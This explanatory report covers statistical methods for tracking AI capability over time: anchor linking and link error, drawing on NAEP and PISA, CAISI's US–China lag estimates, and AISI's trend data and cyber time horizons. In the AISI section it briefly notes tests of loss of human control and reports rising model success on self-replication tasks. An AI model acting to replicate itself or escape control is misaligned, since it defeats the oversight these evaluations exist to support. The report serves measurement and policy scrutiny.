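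Even a question that never changes can become easier. NAEP used a question about acid rain in four science tests between 1978 and 1988. Kolen, drawing on Zwick's work, reports that it became easier, presumably because the news covered acid rain more and not because pupils knew more science. Statisticians call this drift. In 1994 NAEP found that three of its 195 reading trend questions were functioning differently from before, and it treated them as new questions. It ended the science series after 1999 because too much of the content was out of date.

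### How to put two tests on one scale

The simplest version of item response theory, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is 1 unit higher and 88% when it is 2 units higher, and falls to 27% when ability is 1 unit lower. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table of passes and failures most likely.

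The data can only show how far apart abilities and difficulties are. Adding 5 to every ability θ and every difficulty δ leaves each gap θ − δ unchanged, so the predicted chances of success don't change either, and no test result could show which set of numbers is right. The software therefore has to choose a zero point, commonly the average difficulty of the tasks. If next year's tasks are harder on average, the zero moves up, and a test-taker whose ability hasn't changed gets a lower number. An ability of 2.0 in a new fit therefore can't be compared with 2.0 in an old one.

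Anchor tasks, which appear in both tests, solve this problem. The difference between their old and new difficulties shows how far the zero has moved. Here is an invented example with three anchors.

| Anchor task | Difficulty in old fit | Difficulty in new fit | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The average difference is 0.6, so the tester adds 0.6 to every number in the new fit. A model with an ability of 2.0 in the new fit has an ability of 2.6 on the old scale.

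The anchors don't agree exactly, and a different set of three would have given a slightly different shift. The link error measures this uncertainty. It is the standard deviation of the three differences, 0.1, divided by the square root of the number of anchors, so 0.1 ÷ √3, or about 0.06. More anchors would reduce the link error, but more test-takers would not remove it. The same shift applies to every model in the new fit, so a mistake in it doesn't change how the new models rank against each other. It distorts only their comparison with older models, which a forecast of progress depends on.

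Now suppose task C has leaked into the newer models' training data. They solve it far more often than their other results would predict, and its new difficulty comes out at −1.3. With everything else unchanged, its difference is 2.2 and the average shift becomes 1.1. The model's reported ability on the old scale is then 3.1, which overstates progress by 0.5. The model's true chance of solving a task of difficulty 2.6 is 50%, but the inflated figure implies 62%. A forecast that some model would pass 3.0 by that date would be wrongly scored as correct.

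In this case the tester has a warning, because the link error jumps from 0.06 to 0.55. Using the median difference instead of the average would bring the shift back to 0.6. But neither the link error nor the median helps if all three anchors leak. If each becomes 1.5 units easier, the differences are 2.1, 2.0 and 2.2. The shift is 2.1, which overstates ability by 1.5, and the link error is again 0.06. Link error measures how much the differences vary between anchors, so it cannot reveal an error that all the anchors share. NAEP had partly the same problem in 1986, but in the opposite direction, because the new booklets made many old questions harder at once.

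### The link error that PISA publishes

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) has tested 15-year-olds in dozens of countries since 2000, usually every three years. Like NAEP, it reports results for groups, not individuals. *Large-Scale Assessments in International Contexts* (2026) treats this as a defining feature of international assessments, which report how scores are distributed across a population.

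Each PISA round repeats some tasks from earlier rounds, and the OECD does not publish them. Up to 2012 it calculated the link error much as in the example above, from the spread of the shifts across the repeated tasks. Since 2015 it has recalculated earlier results using the newer estimates of task difficulty and measured how far the countries' averages move. PISA originally set its scale so that pupils' scores had a standard deviation of about 100. On that scale, the OECD's published link error for reading is 5.25 points between 2012 and 2015, when most countries switched from paper to computers, and 3.93 points between 2015 and 2018.

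The link error enters the uncertainty of every comparison over time:

standard error of a change = √(first year's standard error² + second year's standard error² + link error²)

Suppose a country's reading average rises by 8 points between 2015 and 2018, and each average has a standard error of 2.5. Without the link error, the 95% margin around the change is 6.9 points, so the improvement looks real. With a link error of 3.93, the margin is 10.4 points, and the rise could be due to chance. Even if the country tested every 15-year-old, the margin would still be 7.7 points. A forecaster who knows the link error in advance can choose a threshold large enough for the series to detect.

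### Applying the method to AI models

CAISI already uses item response theory to place AI models on a single scale. Keeping such a scale comparable across years depends on assumptions that examiners developed for testing pupils, and some of these assumptions suit AI models better than others.

Anchors are harder to keep secret for AI than for school tests, where exposure is already a problem. Stedman reports that in the 1970s pupils scored higher on NAEP questions that had been released. He also points out that the more attention NAEP gets, the more reason schools have to teach to it, which makes it a worse measure of trends. A pupil who has seen a question leaves the age group within a few years, but a developer that obtains an anchor task can train every later model on it. If someone posts the task online, other developers may train on it without meaning to.

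Anchors are especially likely to leak because testers have to send the same ones to hosted models repeatedly. A tester can check for leaks by writing fresh tasks of the same kind after a model's training has ended. If the newest models do much better on the anchors than on the fresh tasks, and older models don't, the anchors have probably leaked or drifted. A programming task that needs a new software library, for example, will drift as people publish examples of how to use it, much as questions about acid rain became easier once the news covered it. In either case the task's difficulty has changed, so the tester should stop using it as an anchor, even without knowing the cause.

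The formula also assumes that if one task is easier than another for one test-taker, it is easier for all of them. This is only roughly true of pupils, and since 2015 PISA has allowed a task to have its own difficulty in a country where results on it are unusual. The assumption can fail more badly for AI models. Multiplying two 12-digit numbers is hard for many language models working without tools but trivial for a model that can run code. If scaffolds gain a code tool between two rounds, arithmetic tasks become easier by much more than essay tasks do, and no single shift can describe both changes.

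Research on language models partly supports this assumption. In *metabench* (2024), Kipnis and colleagues analysed the results of more than 5,000 language models on six benchmarks with 28,632 questions in total. They used item response models to select under 3% of the questions. From the answers to these alone, they could reconstruct a language model's full score on each benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points. Ranking the language models by a single underlying factor also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by total score (rank correlation 0.94).

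*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. It estimates scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions, from 100 selected questions, with an average error of around 2 percentage points. Its version of item response theory is more flexible than the one-parameter model because it gives each language model several abilities and lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that one ability per language model and one difficulty per question would be enough.

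Both results are good evidence that the method can predict a score on a familiar benchmark, but weaker evidence that it can link results across years. Many openly available language models are variants of a few base models, so they tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the difficulties look more universal than they may be. Linking needs the difficulties to hold from one generation of models to the next. A tester could check this by fitting the formula once to older models and once to newer ones, then plotting the two sets of difficulties against each other. If the points lie close to a line with a slope of 1, a single shift is enough to put both sets on the same scale. If they scatter widely, the two generations differ in how they solve problems, and a single scale does not capture those differences.

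Booklet order, the main suspected cause in 1986, is easy to control for in AI tests, because a tester can start a new session for every task so that no earlier question affects the answer. But changes to prompts, tools, token budgets or scoring software can shift AI scores, as changes to the booklets may have shifted NAEP's. A change in token budget is especially hard to correct for. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so anchor tasks could not separate the effect of a larger budget from progress. Testers can instead run a bridge study, which is simpler than NAEP's because they can give the same models the same tasks under both setups and don't need two matched samples of people.

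The greatest advantage of testing AI rather than students is that testers can retest an old model in its original state. Nobody can retest the 17-year-olds of 1984 as they were then. Developers do retire models from public service, but anyone who has stored a model's weights, together with the software and settings from the original test, can run it again with its abilities unchanged and no memory of the earlier test.

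A tester who has stored old models can link two tests by running the same models on both, without any anchor tasks. If an old model had an ability of 1.4 in the old fit and 0.8 in the new one, the zero has moved by 0.6, and averaging this difference over several old models gives the shift. This method also avoids much of the leakage problem, because a model whose weights were fixed in 2025 can't have trained on a task written in 2026. The tester could therefore discard the exposed anchors and write new tasks every year.

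The old models must still be able to solve some of the new tasks, however. If a model fails every task, a lower ability estimate always fits its results better, so the calculation has no finite answer. The same problem occurs in the other direction when a model solves every task. Haertel recounts that ETS had this problem with its 1984 reading data, because many pupils answered every question correctly. ETS solved it by estimating the abilities of whole groups instead of scoring individuals, but that is of little use for a forecast about the single best model.

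Testers can instead build a chain, linking this year's test to last year's models and last year's test to the models of the year before. Uncertainty grows with each link, so four links with independent errors of 0.06 have a combined error of 0.06 × √4, or 0.12. If testers also ran a few older models each year, choosing ones that still solve some of the tasks, they would get links that skip a generation and expose a bad link in the chain.

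Access to the weights may be a bigger obstacle than the statistics. A public body can keep its own copies of open-weight models, but for a closed model it needs the developer to keep the weights and agree to run them again, possibly years after the product has stopped earning money. It would have to secure that agreement before the developer retires the model, because a developer that has lost the weights or the original software can't rerun it.

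## The US government's single capability scale for AI models

CAISI uses the one-parameter model from the previous section to put American and Chinese AI models on one scale and estimate how many months the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. In May 2026 it put the lag at about eight months, and its July results imply about six. The two figures come from different sets of tests, so anyone who uses them to score a forecast needs to know how much of the change came from the models rather than the tests.

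### From separate scores to one scale

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST announced that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

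CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its December 2025 report scored the model on eight benchmarks but gave no overall score, so a reader could conclude that China was far behind or level with the US, depending on the benchmark. According to CAISI, Kimi trailed OpenAI's GPT-5 by 33.5 percentage points on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, and by 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but led by 1.3 points on SMT 2025, a set of school mathematics problems.

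CAISI had an overall score by May 2026, when it published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It calculated the score by fitting the one-parameter statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks.

CAISI can score a model without running it on every benchmark. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the July report on a model from another Chinese developer, lists the 15 benchmarks behind the model's overall score. Nine are in current use, and the other six, including Cybench and MMLU-Pro, are older tests kept in the calculation because earlier models were evaluated on them. CAISI fits all the results together, so it doesn't have to convert one year's scale to another's, but it still needs overlap between old and new results. Four benchmarks appear in both the December and July tables, and all four are public, so they are vulnerable to leaks that can distort comparisons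 between years.

### How CAISI keeps the tests alike

CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. The May report had five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The only benchmark in a domain therefore counts for a fifth of the total, while each of the three mathematics benchmarks counts for a fifteenth. Without these weights, the benchmarks with the most questions would dominate the total.

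For tasks that need tools, CAISI uses one scaffold, the basic agent that comes with AISI's Inspect software. Most of these tasks also have a fixed token budget, which counts some tokens more heavily than others:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is large because the model rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 distinct tokens, or 5 million counting rereads. The run uses 246,000 weighted tokens: 100,000 for output, 46,000 for distinct input and 100,000 for total input. The limit is 1 million for PortBench and the cyber puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

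CAISI also avoids unreliable hosts by downloading the Chinese models' weights and running them on its own cloud servers. It checked its setup for DeepSeek V4 by reproducing the developer's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI reports ability in points that work like Elo ratings in chess. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1260 ± 28 points, and DeepSeek V4 has 800 ± 28.

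ratio of odds = 10^((1260 − 800) ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14 to 1, so it would solve the task about 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 61% of the time. On an easy task, the rates would be 90% for DeepSeek V4 and 99% for GPT-5.5, so easy tasks show little difference between the two models.

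A factor of 14 looks too large beside the benchmark scores. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%, a ratio of only 4.5 in odds. The ratio doesn't go much above 5 on any benchmark except one mathematics test, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The factor of 14 applies to single tasks, and the ratio for a whole benchmark is smaller probably mainly because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. For example, if DeepSeek V4 had a 90% chance of success on half the tasks in a benchmark and a 1% chance on the rest, it would average 45.5%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would average about 56%, which is only 1.5 times the odds for the whole benchmark.

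The margins of 28 points are 95% confidence intervals. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus about 40, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18. Neither the May nor the July report explains how CAISI calculated its intervals, so readers can't tell whether the intervals account for the choice of benchmarks.

The small number of models is another source of doubt. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard estimation tools were developed for human tests, which usually have many test-takers. AI benchmarks have few models and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. Even if all 35 models attempted a task and each had a 50% chance of solving it, the task's estimated difficulty would have a standard error of about 59 points. Many of these errors cancel out across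 hundreds of tasks, but estimates for new benchmarks are less precise because fewer models have taken them.

### From points to months

CAISI reports that DeepSeek V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out roughly eight months before the evaluation. It also plots the leading American and Chinese models by release date and fits a straight line to each group. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, which is also about eight months.

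In the July report, a model belongs to its country's frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from that country. The frontier lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model built to reason at length before answering. CAISI draws a 95% confidence band around each line but gives no interval for the lag.

The conversion from points to months depends on how fast the American frontier is rising. If GPT-5 had about 800 points and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 eight months later, the frontier rose by about 57 points a month. At that rate, an error of 40 points in the gap changes the lag by less than a month. If American progress had been half as fast, a gap of 460 points would have been a lag of 16 months instead of eight. The lag in months can therefore shrink because American developers speed up, even if the gap in points stays the same.

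A lag measured by matching a Chinese model to an older American one is also coarse, because release dates limit the values it can take. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a model every 51 days on average. Matching the Chinese model to the American release before or after would therefore change the lag by almost two months.

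### DeepSeek's results and CAISI's

DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. That implies a much shorter lag than CAISI's estimate of eight months. The September 2025 evaluation had also found differences between developers' scores and outside measurements, particularly in software engineering, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

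Most of the disagreement about DeepSeek V4 comes from the choice of tests. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. It did much worse on three tests that DeepSeek's report did not include.

One of these, PortBench, is an unreleased benchmark that CAISI built. The model receives a working command-line program and must rewrite it in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version and records the percentage it passes. DeepSeek V4 scored 44%, and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that also tests programming, they scored 74% and 79% respectively.

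The gap may be larger on the private test because DeepSeek V4 trained on public problems or close imitations of them. But PortBench also tests a different skill, since rewriting a whole program takes more sustained work than fixing a bug. To tell the two explanations apart, CAISI would need a private test of bug fixing.

CAISI also says that it committed to its full set of benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them based on results. Such a commitment prevents an evaluator from reporting only the benchmarks that make a model look worst. But CAISI published no dated list, so outsiders can't verify the claim. The commitment also applies only to the full set. One chart in the May report shows only the benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 lags, so the overall score, which uses all the benchmarks, is a better guide.

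Committing to the set early doesn't make it neutral either, because CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluations that Chinese models were weaker on cyber tasks than on knowledge tests. CAISI's focus on national security may justify giving cyber a fifth of the weight, but a developer of tutoring software would choose other weights and find a smaller gap.

### The criticism of the May score

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 (a test of abstract reasoning) explain the large difference in Elo. The published scores support this. In a one-parameter statistical model with fixed weights, an AI model's estimated ability depends on its weighted total, not on which tasks it solved. The table uses CAISI's equal weights to show where DeepSeek V4 scored below GPT-5.5.

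| Domain | Percentage points behind GPT-5.5 | Domain average |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond 39 | 39 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 33 | 33 |
| Software engineering | PortBench 34, SWE-bench Verified 7 | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond 6, FrontierScience 5 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 3, SMT 3, PUMaC 0 | 2 |

The average across the five domains is 20 points, and the three benchmarks account for almost nine-tenths of it. This is approximate because CAISI's calculation includes seven more benchmarks, but those are unlikely to change the result much.

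The gap can be real even if it is concentrated in a few tests. Both models score above 95% on the mathematics tests, so harder tests are bound to contribute more to it. The greater weakness is that CTF-Archive-Diamond, the benchmark with the largest effect on the gap, has the least complete data. CAISI ran only part of it on DeepSeek V4 and used the statistical model to estimate the rest.

Brand and Lambert also note that CAISI scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards, so comparing its figures with theirs would be misleading. This does not bias comparisons between models within CAISI's own table, because CAISI scores every model in it by the same rule.

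Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI elicits models' capabilities. CAISI runs each model in a simple loop with basic tools and a fixed budget, while programmers use AI through more elaborate software, such as Claude Code, which developers also use in training. Brand and Lambert want evaluators to test each model with the software preferred for it and prompts written for it. As evidence that simple setups understate what models can do, they cite Bun, a JavaScript tool that moved to another programming language in a million-line change.

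Better elicitation would probably raise most scores, but it is unclear which country's models would gain more. The two critics disagree about the true gap, as Brand believes open models are closer to the frontier and Lambert believes closed models are further ahead. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, which suggests that a larger token budget could even widen the gap CAISI measured.

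Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, had already argued that a single "distance" hides which capabilities the models have. In the May results, for example, DeepSeek V4 was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind in cyber. The commentary *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that standard tests should come from the free market instead of the government. Private indices already exist, but they also have to choose benchmarks and weights.

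In May, CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method "in the near future". In its July report, it described the method more fully than in the May report but did not respond directly to the critics. It also departed from a uniform setup in two places, using a prompt from the developer for mathematics and adjusting its scaffold on one cyber benchmark to match the official version.

### Eight months in May, six in July

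Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. The two release dates are about six months apart, though the July report gives no lag in months. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months old.

CAISI dropped abstract reasoning from its tests between the May and July reports, leaving four domains. If it still weighted domains equally, each counted for a quarter of the total instead of a fifth, but the July report doesn't restate the weights. The number of benchmarks fell from 16 to 15. Outsiders can't list every change because the May report names only nine of its 16 benchmarks.

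Dropping the abstract reasoning test makes the gap between DeepSeek V4 and the current frontier look smaller, because V4 scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on it. The effect on the lag is harder to predict, because the lag depends on older American models' scores on that test, which the May report doesn't give. If GPT-5 did poorly on it, dropping the test could even have made the Chinese lag look longer.

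CAISI also added ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the code and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI reports the share of 16 possible steps that the model completes, averaged across the flaws. Each attempt has a limit of 300 messages.

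American models may also have benefited from how CAISI ran them. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards, the filters that cause refusals, when it tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who downloaded the model would. This setup suits a comparison of maximum capability, but ordinary users of the filtered public versions may find a smaller gap on cyber tasks. The setup probably does not explain the change since May, because GPT-5.5's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond stayed the same to within rounding.

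The definition of the frontier may have changed too. The main chart in the May report covered only publicly released models, while the July caption omits that restriction. The July results table includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared with 50 organisations, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. If CAISI included Mythos Preview in the American trend line, the line would be steeper, but GLM-5.2 would still match GPT-5.2.

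A direct comparison of the two Chinese models is the clearest evidence about the fall from eight months to six. The figures below are percentages from the July report.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (partly estimated) | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | no result | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| PortBench | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
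| FrontierScience | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 98.7 |

Outside cyber, the two models score nearly the same, and each difference is small enough to be due to chance. If the four domains are weighted equally, GLM-5.2 is about 2 percentage points ahead on the tests that both models took, mostly because of its lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond. In May, each percentage point of average score corresponded to about 23 points on CAISI's scale. At that rate, GLM-5.2's lead would equal about 50 points, or roughly one month of American progress.

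But GLM-5.2 came out about two months after CAISI tested DeepSeek V4. On this rough calculation, the lag should have grown slightly, to around nine months, instead of falling to six. The fall probably comes more from the changed tests, or from the imprecision of matching one model to another, than from faster Chinese progress. CAISI could settle this by publishing scores for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and both Chinese models on both the May and July sets of benchmarks. The July report only plots overall scores on a chart, whereas the May report gave the numbers.

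Even GLM-5.2's small lead over DeepSeek V4 is uncertain. Z.ai supplied a prompt for the mathematics tests that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. If those are percentage points, removing the prompt would lower the four-domain average by 1.25 to 2.5 points, about as much as GLM-5.2's entire lead. DeepSeek's mathematics scores are the same as in May after rounding, so CAISI probably did not rerun its tests with the new prompt.

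A model's score can depend heavily on which tests an evaluator can run, as with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Because of how the model was hosted, CAISI and UK AISI ran only some of their cyber tests on it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses only ExploitBench to place the model on the cyber scale, and gives it a wider confidence interval than the other models. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

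The same assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9, in the GLM report earlier that month. The assessment does not explain the difference. A forecast that GLM-5.2 would exceed 23% would have been right under the assessment but wrong under the GLM report, though both are official documents.

CAISI has also dropped some results. It published censorship scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, but warned that they weren't comparable with earlier ones because it had expanded the set of questions. The GLM-5.2 report has no censorship scores. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Secretary whether CAISI would test for censorship in future. The capability series has also stalled, with no regular assessments released since August, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

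### Other estimates of the lag

The size of the lag has become a political question. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. By that argument, a country with an eight-month lead could slow down for twice as long as one with a four-month lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Khanna suggested in his letter that China might be only three to six months behind, although the department he was writing to had published an eight-month estimate in May.

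Other organisations mostly find a shorter lag than CAISI did in May. Epoch AI has put it at about four months, and AISI at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Brand and Lambert read Epoch AI's index as showing a gap of three to seven months between open and closed models since early 2025.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index that also uses item response theory, but it estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, while CAISI estimates one for each task. Epoch AI can therefore use published scores without seeing the answers to individual questions, so it can more easily include many benchmarks. But its index depends more on other people's test setups. Epoch AI also updates its data periodically, so a model's score can change after publication.

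Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different groups of models. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Brand and Lambert's figure compares open models with closed ones. The groups overlap because many leading Chinese models are open, but American companies also release open models. If an American model took the lead among open models, the lag between open and closed models would shrink while the lag between China and the United States stayed the same.

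Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that each benchmark belongs to a period in which developers compete on particular skills, such as reasoning or using tools. An American company jumps ahead at the start of each period and the others catch up, so the lag rises and falls. Cloutier and colleagues reject a single continuous trend because a straight line through several periods would average out these cycles. They instead choose new tests for each period and measure how long open models take to pass the first leading closed model.

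On Cloutier and colleagues' tests of tool use, GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months, which agrees with CAISI's July result. Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. These results are some evidence that six months is about right for GLM-5.2, and they suggest that the eight-month estimate from May may be a little high. But Cloutier and colleagues chose their benchmarks partly by personal taste, with help from Brand, who had criticised CAISI's method. They also prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may outscore it on their composite.

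Later headlines differ even more. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at 3%, down from 9% in May. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

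The two reports don't necessarily contradict each other. A 3% difference in scores on one benchmark can't be converted into a lag in time without knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. If American models had stayed just above that level for nine months, a 3% gap and a nine-month lag could both be correct.

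## The UK AI Security Institute's capability trends

AISI describes its results in human terms, such as the experience a task usually requires or the time a skilled person needs to finish it. CAISI's scale only measures how far apart models are, so a score of 800 points means little to a reader who doesn't know the other models. AISI also uses its task times to estimate how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is doubling. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, and in February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months.

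### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the British government published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of tests, starting in November 2023, on more than 30 models. The tests cover cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, long tasks that a model does alone, loss of human control, the safeguards that developers add to models, and effects on society such as political persuasion. In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government promises to use the findings in policy decisions and in dealings with AI companies.

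AISI usually gave a model ten attempts at each task. The model's score is the average of its success rates on the tasks. AISI calculates the standard error from how much those success rates differ between tasks, so adding tasks reduces it much more than repeating the same ones.

The charts show the best score so far as a line that rises whenever a new model beats all the earlier ones. The line can never fall, so a lucky high score stays in place until a later model beats it. If three equally capable models take a test, the line ends at the highest of their scores, even though the scores differ only by chance. AISI warns readers not to make much of small differences.

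| What AISI measured | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on 11 self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
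| Score on biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher (2025) |

These gains are far larger than sampling error could explain, but some are easy to misread. The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher is still only about 61%. A perfect score would be 163% above the experts, so this series must eventually flatten even if models keep learning biology. The self-replication result covers 11 of the 20 tasks in AISI's benchmark.

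The report also defines an apprentice in two ways. An apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience in the glossary, but less than one year in the list of milestones. A forecaster could ignore the labels if the tasks were public, but AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Withholding the details also helps keep the tasks out of training data.

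AISI doesn't name the models or their developers either, because it wanted to show broad trends rather than rank companies, so outsiders can't match a step in a chart to a particular release or try to reproduce the result. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called the report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far". She may well be right, but readers can't check much of that evidence themselves.

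AISI acknowledges that its scores may understate what models can do. It often couldn't retrain the models for a task, didn't give them the largest possible token budgets and didn't always build a scaffold to suit them. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the scaffold and prompts raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic one needed.

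The charts may make progress look slower than it was. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later, updated version but plotted the result at the original release date. Some early scores are therefore too high for their dates, which flattens the trend. AISI also says that the report is not a forecast and that success in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world.

AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions. As of 26 October 2026, its blog listed many results for individual models but no second edition. A forecast of the apprentice-level figure in the next edition could not yet be scored.

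### From task results to a doubling time

AISI calculates its cyber time horizons from its "narrow cyber suite". Each task is a self-contained puzzle in which the model must find and exploit a weakness, for example in a website or a compiled program. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute first assigns every task the time a human expert would need. It then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve to the results, assuming that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

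AISI took the method from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software tasks. The standard curve is:

chance of success = σ(b × log₂(H ÷ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, H is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same function as in item response theory. The main difference from CAISI's calculation is that human time sets a task's difficulty, rather than the models' own results. If the human times are right, AISI can add new tasks without anchors, because an hour of expert work means the same every year.

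A model's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%. If H is 64 minutes and b is 0.69, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 64-minute task, an 80% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a task of a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so headlines about the same model could differ by a factor of four if they use different levels. The December report used the 50% level, and AISI's 2026 posts mostly use 80%. AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens per task.

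To get a doubling time, AISI takes the models that were the most capable when they came out and fits an exponential curve to their horizons by release date. This is the same as plotting the logarithm of the horizon against time and fitting a straight line. If the line rises by one doubling every D months, then:

growth over m months = 2^(m ÷ D)

### From eight months to less than five

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months at both the 50% and the 80% level. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the 80% level. Horizons grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year if they double every eight months, and by a factor of 5.9 if they double every 4.7 months. After two years, a 16-minute horizon would reach about two hours on the slower trend and more than nine hours on the faster one.

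The two estimates are not directly comparable. The 4.7-month figure describes growth since late 2024, when models that reason at length appeared, while the December report traces cyber task length back to early 2023. That report also relied on experts' estimates of how long each task takes, but by May 2026 AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks. The later starting date or the new task times could explain some of the apparent acceleration. AISI could check this by recalculating the November estimate with the current task times and the later starting date.

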